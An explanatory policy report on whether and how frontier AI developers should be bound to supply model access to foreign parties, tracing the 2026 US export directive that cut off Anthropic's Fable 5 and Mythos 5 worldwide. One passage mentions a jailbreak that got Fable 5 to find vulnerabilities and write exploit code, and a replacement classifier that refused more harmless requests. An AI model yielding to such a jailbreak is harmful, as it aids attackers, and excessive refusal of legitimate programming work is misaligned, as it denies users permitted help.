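# Obligations to share access to frontier AI models with foreign parties

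## What it means to owe someone access to an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and everyone else uses them on terms that the companies or their governments can change. An access obligation is a binding duty to let another party use a model. Without one, a supplier that sells access or grants it as a favour can withdraw it whenever it wishes.

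Proposals to secure access for countries without frontier developers date back to at least 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would promote access to advanced AI across borders. The paper compared it to Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. It also identified two difficulties. A general-purpose model can do harm as well as good, which limits how widely it can be shared, and the countries that most need it often lack the infrastructure to use it. Demand for access has since become firmer, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on an expert workshop of June 2026, expects countries to seek "assured access" to foreign models while building some capacity at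 home in case the assurance fails.

### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The provider, the developer that runs the model and supplies access to it, loads the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre. A user sends a request over the internet, the chips compute a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the provider returns the reply without giving the user the model. Each token requires more computation, so the provider's chips limit how many requests it can serve at once, a limit called its inference capacity.

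Access to a model is a service that the provider performs afresh with every request. The provider can end it in minutes by refusing the next request, whereas a ministry that receives a document keeps it. Access also differs from a software licence. In *Cut Off*, an essay on the coming scarcity of frontier access, Leicht points out that a firm like Microsoft could add a customer at very little cost, while the leading AI developers keep running short of chips and cutting back what they offer. He calls the provision of access a "zero-sum game". That seems right for any given month, when the chips are in place and busy, but less so over several years, because providers can build more data centres, as Leicht himself wants them to.

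Falling prices do less than one might hope to reduce the cost of meeting an obligation to supply frontier models. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the cost per token has dropped quickly. Leicht responds that the drop makes last year's capability cheap, while the newest model tends to cost more to run than its predecessor did.

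Volume also affects quality. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that models do better at mathematics and general reasoning when they use more computation on a problem. Two recipients with the same model but very different allotments therefore do not have equivalent access. If an agreement names a model but no volume, the provider is free to ration its use.

### Five forms of access

An agreement can promise anything from an ordinary account to the model's weights. The forms below are listed roughly from least to most control for the recipient, which may be a foreign government, company or institution.

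**Public interface.** The recipient uses the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send requests to the model. It can build products with the model, within the provider's terms and usage limits. The provider can slow the service, raise the price, change the safeguards, retire the model or close the account.

**Gated access.** The provider supplies a model only to users whom it or its government has approved, giving them capabilities that the public does not get. The best-known cases are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which offer selected organisations models that are strong at finding software flaws. The provider can withdraw approval as well as service, and the approver can change. CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the US administration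 had begun to decide which companies got the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official disputed that the administration approves releases. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that access tiers can be reasonable and asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those excluded. A recipient with a right to gated access would want these terms written into the agreement.

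**Pre-release testing access.** A public body gets a model before release to evaluate it. Testers can see far more than customers do. OpenAI's agreements with four private evaluators extend to training data, source code and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But testers may use this access only for testing, so they gain knowledge of the model and hardly any use of it, which makes this kind of access a little awkward to place in the ordering. If the provider withdraws access, the body keeps its findings but learns nothing about the next model. Britain's AI Security Institute was briefly in that position in autumn 2026, when the White House stopped its access and then relented (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The depth of access also needs defining.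 RUSI observes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but never explains what that means.

**Weights hosted in the recipient's country under the provider's control.** The model runs in a local data centre, where the provider's staff and software guard the weights. Requests and data can stay in the country, and the recipient gains leverage because the building and its power supply fall under its law. Leicht proposes a trade along these lines, in which American data centres get cheap energy in return for guaranteed access, and a company that reneged would lose power to its data centre. The provider can still shut the model down, withhold new versions or delete the weights. It also takes on a new risk, since the weights may be easier to steal from a poorly secured foreign data centre.

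Hosting a model abroad does not put it beyond the reach of the provider's government either. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", which means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the rule places duties on companies that hold the chips after export, including foreign data-centre operators. The underlying restrictions concern companies from China and certain other countries, and the rule was not yet in force when WilmerHale wrote. Still, the department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, so a drafter who relies on a government's current interpretation of its own rules should expect that interpretation to change.

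A recipient given **a full copy of the weights** can run the model on its own machines, retrain it for its own languages, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model after release, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A licence still applies, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the alleged military use of Meta's downloadable models, which Meta's terms prohibited, as a sign that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. The provider can still refuse to share the successor model. The recipient must find its own inference capacity, and Dennis and colleagues warn that running even a free model can be costly.

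Drafting cannot remove the conflict between the two ends of this range. A provider can stop a customer who is preparing a cyberattack by revoking access, but the provider or its government can cut off a recipient for any other reason in the same way. Only a full copy of the model protects the recipient from being cut off, and it gives the same protection to anyone who steals or inherits the copy. *Beyond the Binary* describes intermediate channels in which vetted researchers work with a model without holding the raw weights. These channels are useful, but whoever runs them can still revoke access. Any obligation short of a full copy therefore has to say when the provider may do so.

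### Obligation, sale, programme, declaration

Providers have no obligation to continue much of the access that foreigners have today. In an ordinary sale, the customer pays and the provider supplies access for as long as it chooses. A commercial contract can, however, oblige the provider to maintain access. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, advises middle powers to negotiate formal partnerships in which they offer frontier companies some specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing infrastructure. Whether that guarantee has any force depends on what the recipient can claim if the supply stops.

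A voluntary programme can be large and well run without giving anyone a claim to access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported plans to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, with the Commerce Department keeping the power to withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues mention a US government pledge of $100 million for capacity building and wider access to AI in developing countries, but such a pledge gives nobody a right to use a particular model.

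A political declaration commits its signatories to a general aim. China's Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" one of its three fundamental principles, which Dennis and colleagues interpret as including access to AI products and services, but a recipient could not sue for access to a model under that principle. The G7 summit of June 2026 did not produce even a political commitment of this kind. There was talk of an agreement on broader access for member countries, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House responded by saying it had "an open line of communication" with allies.

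Perhaps the closest thing to a binding duty already in force is in the EU's AI Act. RUSI notes that the Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. This power covers inspection and does not give European hospitals or ministries a right to use the models. A full access obligation would state who owes which model to whom, in what form and volume, for how long, and what happens if supply stops.

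### The party that has not signed

Besides the provider and the recipient, an access obligation involves the home state, whose law governs the provider and can forbid or compel it to supply access. Drafters can easily overlook the home state because it does not need to sign the access contract.

A provider's promise to give a foreign customer access depends largely on whether the provider's home state lets it keep that promise. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export-control directive on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and began disabling both for every customer that day. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but complied. Even a firmly worded promise to a foreign customer would not have kept the service running.

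A recipient that switches to a supplier in another country becomes dependent on that supplier's home state instead. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both Washington and Beijing as tightening control over frontier models. Having the home state sign the agreement would help, but only if the recipient trusts it to keep its commitment. Stanford FSI's memo reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage.

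### Access as against money, chips or know-how

"Sharing AI" can mean sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds, according to the GovAI typology by Dennis and colleagues. A loosely worded treaty could let a state meet its obligation with whichever is cheapest.

Development resources are the computing power, data, skilled people and information about training models that let a recipient build or adapt its own AI systems. Computing power is the most flexible, since the same chips can train a new model, adjust an existing one or run an application. But the resources depend on one another, so a country with chips but no engineers gains little. Having chips also does not give a recipient access to a frontier model, since it can run only models whose weights it can obtain.

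A recipient of shared access avoids the cost of developing a model but depends on the developer. It may also be unable to afford the access. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a year of the standard $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. They discuss subsidies, export credit and lower prices for poorer regions as remedies. They add that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, which an obligation to share models would not fix.

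Financial proceeds could be shared as a portion of company profits or tax revenue, or as dividends from a global fund. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that this option gives recipients the most flexibility but may do little for countries that want to be involved in the technology itself. Money also buys access only if someone is free to sell it, so a well-funded recipient could still go without a model if the developer's home state shuts it out.

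### What a drafter has to settle

It helps to answer the following questions in order when drafting or judging such an agreement, because each answer limits the possible answers to the next.

1. How have foreign users gained and lost access so far, and on whose orders?
2. Is a binding obligation worth having, given its costs and the risks of spreading powerful models?
3. Whom should it bind, the provider or the home state or both, and through what kind of instrument?
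4. How much access is there to share once the provider's own uses and the home market's prior claims have come off the top, and who does the sum?
5. How much room should the provider and the home state keep to use their own judgement, above all about national security?
6. How does the provider check that the recipient guards the model against theft and misuse, and how does the recipient check that it is getting what it was promised?
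7. What can the recipient do when the provider stops?

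## How foreign access was granted, cut off and restored in 2026

In the spring of 2026, an American developer could decide largely on its own which foreigners used its strongest model. By July, according to press reports, the US government was approving the lists of foreign users. Most of the record concerns one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it covers barely six months. It is still probably the best evidence of what happens to foreign access when no one is obliged to provide it.

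### Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company was keeping this general-purpose model off general sale because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. All eleven launch partners were American, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

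Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The announcement included no minimum term or guaranteed volume for any partner.

Europeans wanted access almost at once. According to Politico's reporting, recounted in Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), EU institutions openly demanded it, while only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and working in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding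 Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic had worked on the expansion with the US government and others for several weeks, but it presented the choice of partners as its own.

That same day the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. As RUSI explains, the order sets up a "voluntary" preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other trusted partner does. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so a foreign customer cannot tell in advance whether the order applies to the next model it hopes to use.

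### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test the safeguards.

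At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic would need an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

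The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, with no exemption for allies. US rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation not incorporated there, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under the rules on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a visiting foreign researcher in Boston as well as to a bank in Frankfurt, and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too.

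Lutnick gave few facts to support his stated reason for the restriction. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. One of the regulations he cited covers such users, but only in a defined set of countries. Harvard Law Review calls it odd to base a worldwide restriction on that regulation, and notes that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

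Anthropic learned by word of mouth that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company later traced this belief to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The administration also says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

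Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its tests are sound, a Chinese intelligence service could have obtained anything this jailbreak provided from a Chinese model. A defender of the directive could reply that one jailbreak makes others more likely, and that officials had to act before they knew how far the problem went.

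Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. The directive may have had nothing to do with this dispute, but foreign customers had no say in the dispute either, and could not tell whether it was why they had just lost service.

**Why everyone lost access.** The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many requests come from software, such as a sales platform or automated agent that a company has built the model into. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access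 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign staff who use such tools may be receiving a deemed export.

Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers could switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The note advises companies to check a substitute model against their own policies, their promises to customers and the rules of their sector, so even this switch took work. A parity clause, which promises foreigners the same models on the same terms as customers in the home state, would not have helped that weekend, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too.

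**Whether the order was lawful.** The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The department relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

Several lawyers doubted that the power extended this far. Customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights or code, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Its earlier advice on rented computing power supported the same view. Commerce might argue that access is equivalent to release because of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Harvard Law Review responds that the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the version of ordinary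 software that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Neither these doubts nor an open letter of protest to Lutnick, signed that Sunday by more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, kept the models running. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Representative Liccardo's office dated 18 June, described the action as a significant new application of export controls to advanced AI. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, and a week later the department lifted the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A single department could therefore cut off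 access worldwide by letter, with no procedure for allies to object.

### The talks at Evian

The G7 summit opened in the French resort of Evian on 15 June, three days after the letter. Diplomats told Reuters that national representatives discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the fringes of the opening dinner. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, their idea was to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. One diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies. Anyone drafting such a scheme would have to settle that point first, because admitting individual companies would not give their governments access.

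The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the G7 leaders for lunch on 17 June. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, planned to push for European access, a diplomat told Bloomberg (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said safe European access to the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europeans and Americans, because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are interconnected (The National, 2026). The trusted-partners scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

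None of this reached the text that the leaders adopted. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has a single paragraph on frontier models. In it the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, ask a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph does not promise access or mention trusted partners. The leaders also call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but that call is non-binding and appears in a passage about energy and other commodities, written with the Strait of Hormuz in mind.

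At his closing press conference, Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security, and that ministers would finalise the work in September (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Sharing security findings would not in itself give them access to one another's models. He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes without ending cooperation among democracies.

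Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks the summit's digital commitments were few but substantive, and mentions reports of a US-led coalition built on a trusted-partner programme. RUSI saw nothing conclusive in the summit, and the leaders' own statement supports RUSI's view on access.

### Access returns in two stages

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. The company no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. It still needed one to supply Mythos 5 to anyone else, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic describes the approved organisations as American. An Italian engineer at an American company named in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but an Italian utility could not, even if Anthropic had vetted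 it for Glasswing three weeks earlier.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Tech Policy Press wrote that his letter did little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls for this purpose.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it was cut off. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic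 has described their view fairly, it weakens the case for having cut off Fable 5.

Lutnick explained the decision differently, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that his department had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, but the US government ended the dispute with firmer promises of access than it had before. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 but received no assurance that they wouldn't lose it again.

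Foreign access to Mythos 5 was not restored along with access to Fable 5. Although the controls on Mythos 5 no longer applied, on 30 June Anthropic was supplying it only to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating with the government" about its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. A recipient that watches only for the repeal of a legal ban can miss that a model is still being withheld. The provider may keep withholding it because of an understanding with its government, in which case the recipient has no order to challenge.

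### Lists and requests

OpenAI had a similar experience in June, though the government made a request and did not publish an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI staggered the release and said that such government reviews were not sustainable.

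The practice seemed to become more established in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. "Voluntary" means less than it did before 12 June, because a developer that declines to take part knows that the Commerce Department can send another letter.

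American companies were also unsure how to get approval, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes. The administration's "trusted partner" programme lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can, and membership had become one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. It is unclear how far this programme overlaps with the scheme of the same name that diplomats discussed at Evian. Foreign applicants face more uncertainty because they must work out which list they need to be on as well as how to join it.

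The European Union continued to seek access to Mythos. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. For the time being, he said, it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, which Europeans expected to cover frontier models. Regnier added that EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

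In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios pointed out that they did so while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Joining evidently did not secure that access. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with the American system where they could and build around it where they could not. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology wanted trusted partners to help set the controls, so that all of them applied similar standards and none had rules imposed on it.

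### Britain's testers are told to wait

Britain had a different and, by most accounts, better kind of access. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, routinely tested advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, Mint reported, citing Politico. An American official said this was "because they're American companies". The government also wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw each model.

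Anthropic did not give the institute access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said it was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, admitted the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. The damage was therefore partial, but missing even one new model is a problem for a testing body because it knows least about the newest models.

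In October the White House reversed its position. The Telegraph reported that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher's summary of that report describes an order and a ban, whereas Politico had described a request. Whether it was an order or a request would matter a great deal in court, but Anthropic withheld the model either way.

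On 6 October Anthropic announced that security teams could apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members would move to a tier called Specialized Access. The tiers make it clearer to applicants what they are applying for, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Who decided, and what a recipient could invoke

| Date in 2026 | What happened to foreign access | Who decided |
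|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing opened with American launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| 12 June | Foreign persons lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department; Anthropic switched both off for everyone in order to comply |
| June | GPT-5.6 went first to vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
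| 26 June | Listed American organisations and their foreign staff regained Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department |
| 30 June to 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | The Commerce Department lifted the controls; Anthropic restored the service |
| July | New Glasswing and Daybreak partners needed approval | The US administration, according to CNBC's sources; the White House called this voluntary |
| September | The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, after a White House request |
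| October | The UK institute regained early access, according to the Telegraph | The White House |

No foreign recipient appears to have invoked a right to the models at any step. Glasswing's members belonged to a programme whose terms Anthropic set. The British institute tested models with developers' agreement, and it regained access through a minister's lobbying. The AI Act lets the EU require access for evaluation, but the Commission was seeking Mythos through talks about joining Glasswing. Fable 5's paying customers had contracts, but the directive overrode them.

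Legion Legaltech's lawsuit, which came closest to a legal remedy, challenged the government's authority over Anthropic. A win would have allowed the company to supply foreigners again without obliging it to keep doing so.

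## Whether to make access an obligation

Foreign users had no right to the models in June 2026, but it does not follow that anyone should have granted them one. The recipient most needs the obligation to hold in a crisis, which is also when the provider and its home state will most want to be free to refuse access. A government that hosts frontier developers will want to know what it gets in return. A government that hosts none has to consider whether a promise of access is worth more than building a model with its neighbours or using a free model that is somewhat worse.

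### Keeping access discretionary

The US administration has shown its position mostly through its conduct. Axios describes an approach to alliances in which shared values are no longer enough and a partner has to help the United States win the AI race. Donald Trump told the outlet that the country was "leading everybody by a lot". If he is right, every ally wants access that Washington can withhold, and promising it without conditions would give up that bargaining power.

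*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, raises a related worry. It warns that without sustained US leverage, American AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

The administration's other reason is security. Dennis and colleagues list added risk among the main difficulties of sharing AI, because more people can reach dangerous capabilities and because rivalry may lead developers to cut corners. If a government has bound itself to supply a model that is good at breaking into computers and then learns of a jailbreak, it has to choose between continuing to supply the model and breaking its word.

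So far the US government has avoided an obligation to provide access. It promotes American technology as a foundation for other countries' "sovereign AI", but Lawfare notes that the White House science office has not guaranteed uninterrupted access independent of export licensing and policy discretion.

Critics reply that a threat to withhold models works only until customers have arranged to do without them. IFP, a think tank that studied the US export programme, argues that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing. A defender of discretion can answer that the European Union joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in the same month that it lost access to the models, so withholding them seems to have done Washington little harm.

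One month is too short to settle this, because alternatives take years to build. Contracts would be better evidence than speeches. If European banks and ministries have moved large amounts of work off American models since June, the leverage is already shrinking. Renewals on worse terms would instead suggest that the administration judged its position correctly.

The security argument is easier to accept, but it justifies only vetting recipients and suspending those that leak or misuse a model. It does not justify denying an ally that has passed the vetting any claim to access. A record showing that approved foreign users leaked or misused gated models more often than American ones did would strengthen the administration's argument.

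### Promising access to keep allies as customers

In *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar argue that the United States should become the world's default AI supplier before China has a credible alternative. They doubt that the market will achieve this alone, because buyers often cannot judge what AI will be worth to them, exporters struggle to coordinate and to finance projects, and companies prefer lucrative customers to strategic ones. They propose a programme for treaty allies and for undecided countries in the Global South. The US government would assemble exporters into consortia, use diplomacy to address worries about sovereignty, and take on some of the financial risk.

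In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht connects this to assurance of supply. He argues that if an exporter cannot offer a country acceptable terms, it will lose the sale and drive the country to build its own inferior models. On this view, a firm promise of access is part of what makes the product worth buying.

The official American AI Exports Program helps countries buy and install American AI, but the details announced in 2026 do not oblige anyone to keep supplying a model afterwards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced them in India. According to the Atlantic Council, they include work for partner countries' leading AI companies, new financing, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help governments use AI.

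IFP raises the objection that importers may find long-term partnerships coercive. A country whose hospitals and tax office are organised around one supplier is easier to pressure. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that American companies address this worry by selling closed frontier models to trusted markets and offering open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to countries that want to adapt and audit the technology without depending on American servers. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it rents out the computing power on which customers run open models. Even with open-weight exports, access to the strongest closed models would remain just as easy to revoke.

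Supporters of a promise and supporters of discretion disagree about the state of America's lead over China in AI. The February paper says the lead is narrowing, while Trump says it is large. If Chinese models are catching up, allies have an alternative, and a promise may keep them from switching. If the lead is growing, a promise gives away something allies would have paid for anyway. Useful evidence would include China's share of AI use in allied countries and the reasons buyers give for choosing Chinese models.

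### China's alternative

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. China has since built an institution around that position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. One country, Kazakhstan, joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

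Washington may try to stop others from doing the same. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, says that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department appears to know whether it sent the letter. Brookings points out that the wording doesn't mention China, so it could apply to independent projects among America's allies.

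China's more practical offer is the models themselves. Stauffacher notes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) that China releases several of its leading models with open weights, so users keep whatever they have downloaded.

But releasing one model creates no duty to release the next. Leicht questions whether anyone can be sure that China will continue once other countries rely on it. A country whose developers are looking for users abroad also gives up fairly little by opposing exclusive groups. A harder test will come when a Chinese company has a model as good at exploiting software as Mythos 5 and must decide whether to publish the weights. If it publishes them, or if the new organisation gives its members a written claim to future models, China's offer should count for more than an American promise subject to licensing.

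### Access in return for safety commitments

Access could also be exchanged for something that the provider's home state wants. Dennis and colleagues describe a trade in which a country receives the benefits of AI if it complies with safety protocols. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology.

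*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the comparison in most detail. In its proposal, an international agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly, and also promote access and the sharing of benefits. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce this restriction because many steps in producing AI chips involve only one to three companies each, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item.

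Belfield's main incentive is chips, and model access would work differently. A delivered chip runs for years and the supplier cannot easily take it back, so chips are a good reward. They are a slow punishment, though, because the supplier can withhold only the next shipment. A supplier can cut off model access at the next request, which makes the punishment faster but the reward less attractive.

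Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be less effective if developers learned to train frontier models across scattered data centres. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* (2026) reports that techniques for doing this have matured quickly since 2023, though nobody has demonstrated the newest ones at the scale of the largest models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and would confine clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100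 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) to monitored buildings. Other countries could receive benefits for joining, including security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and might face sanctions if they refused.

By the paper's estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the permitted computation to train its R1 model. A country with a developer that advanced would therefore have to give up training at a scale it had already reached. It would also depend on the two states that would initially make up the executive council and hold a veto over the agreement's technical body. Use of someone else's infrastructure seems like little compensation for that, unless the country already shares MIRI's fears. But access would be worth more under a halt than it is today in one respect, because the frontier would stop moving and a recipient cut off from new models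 would fall behind more slowly.

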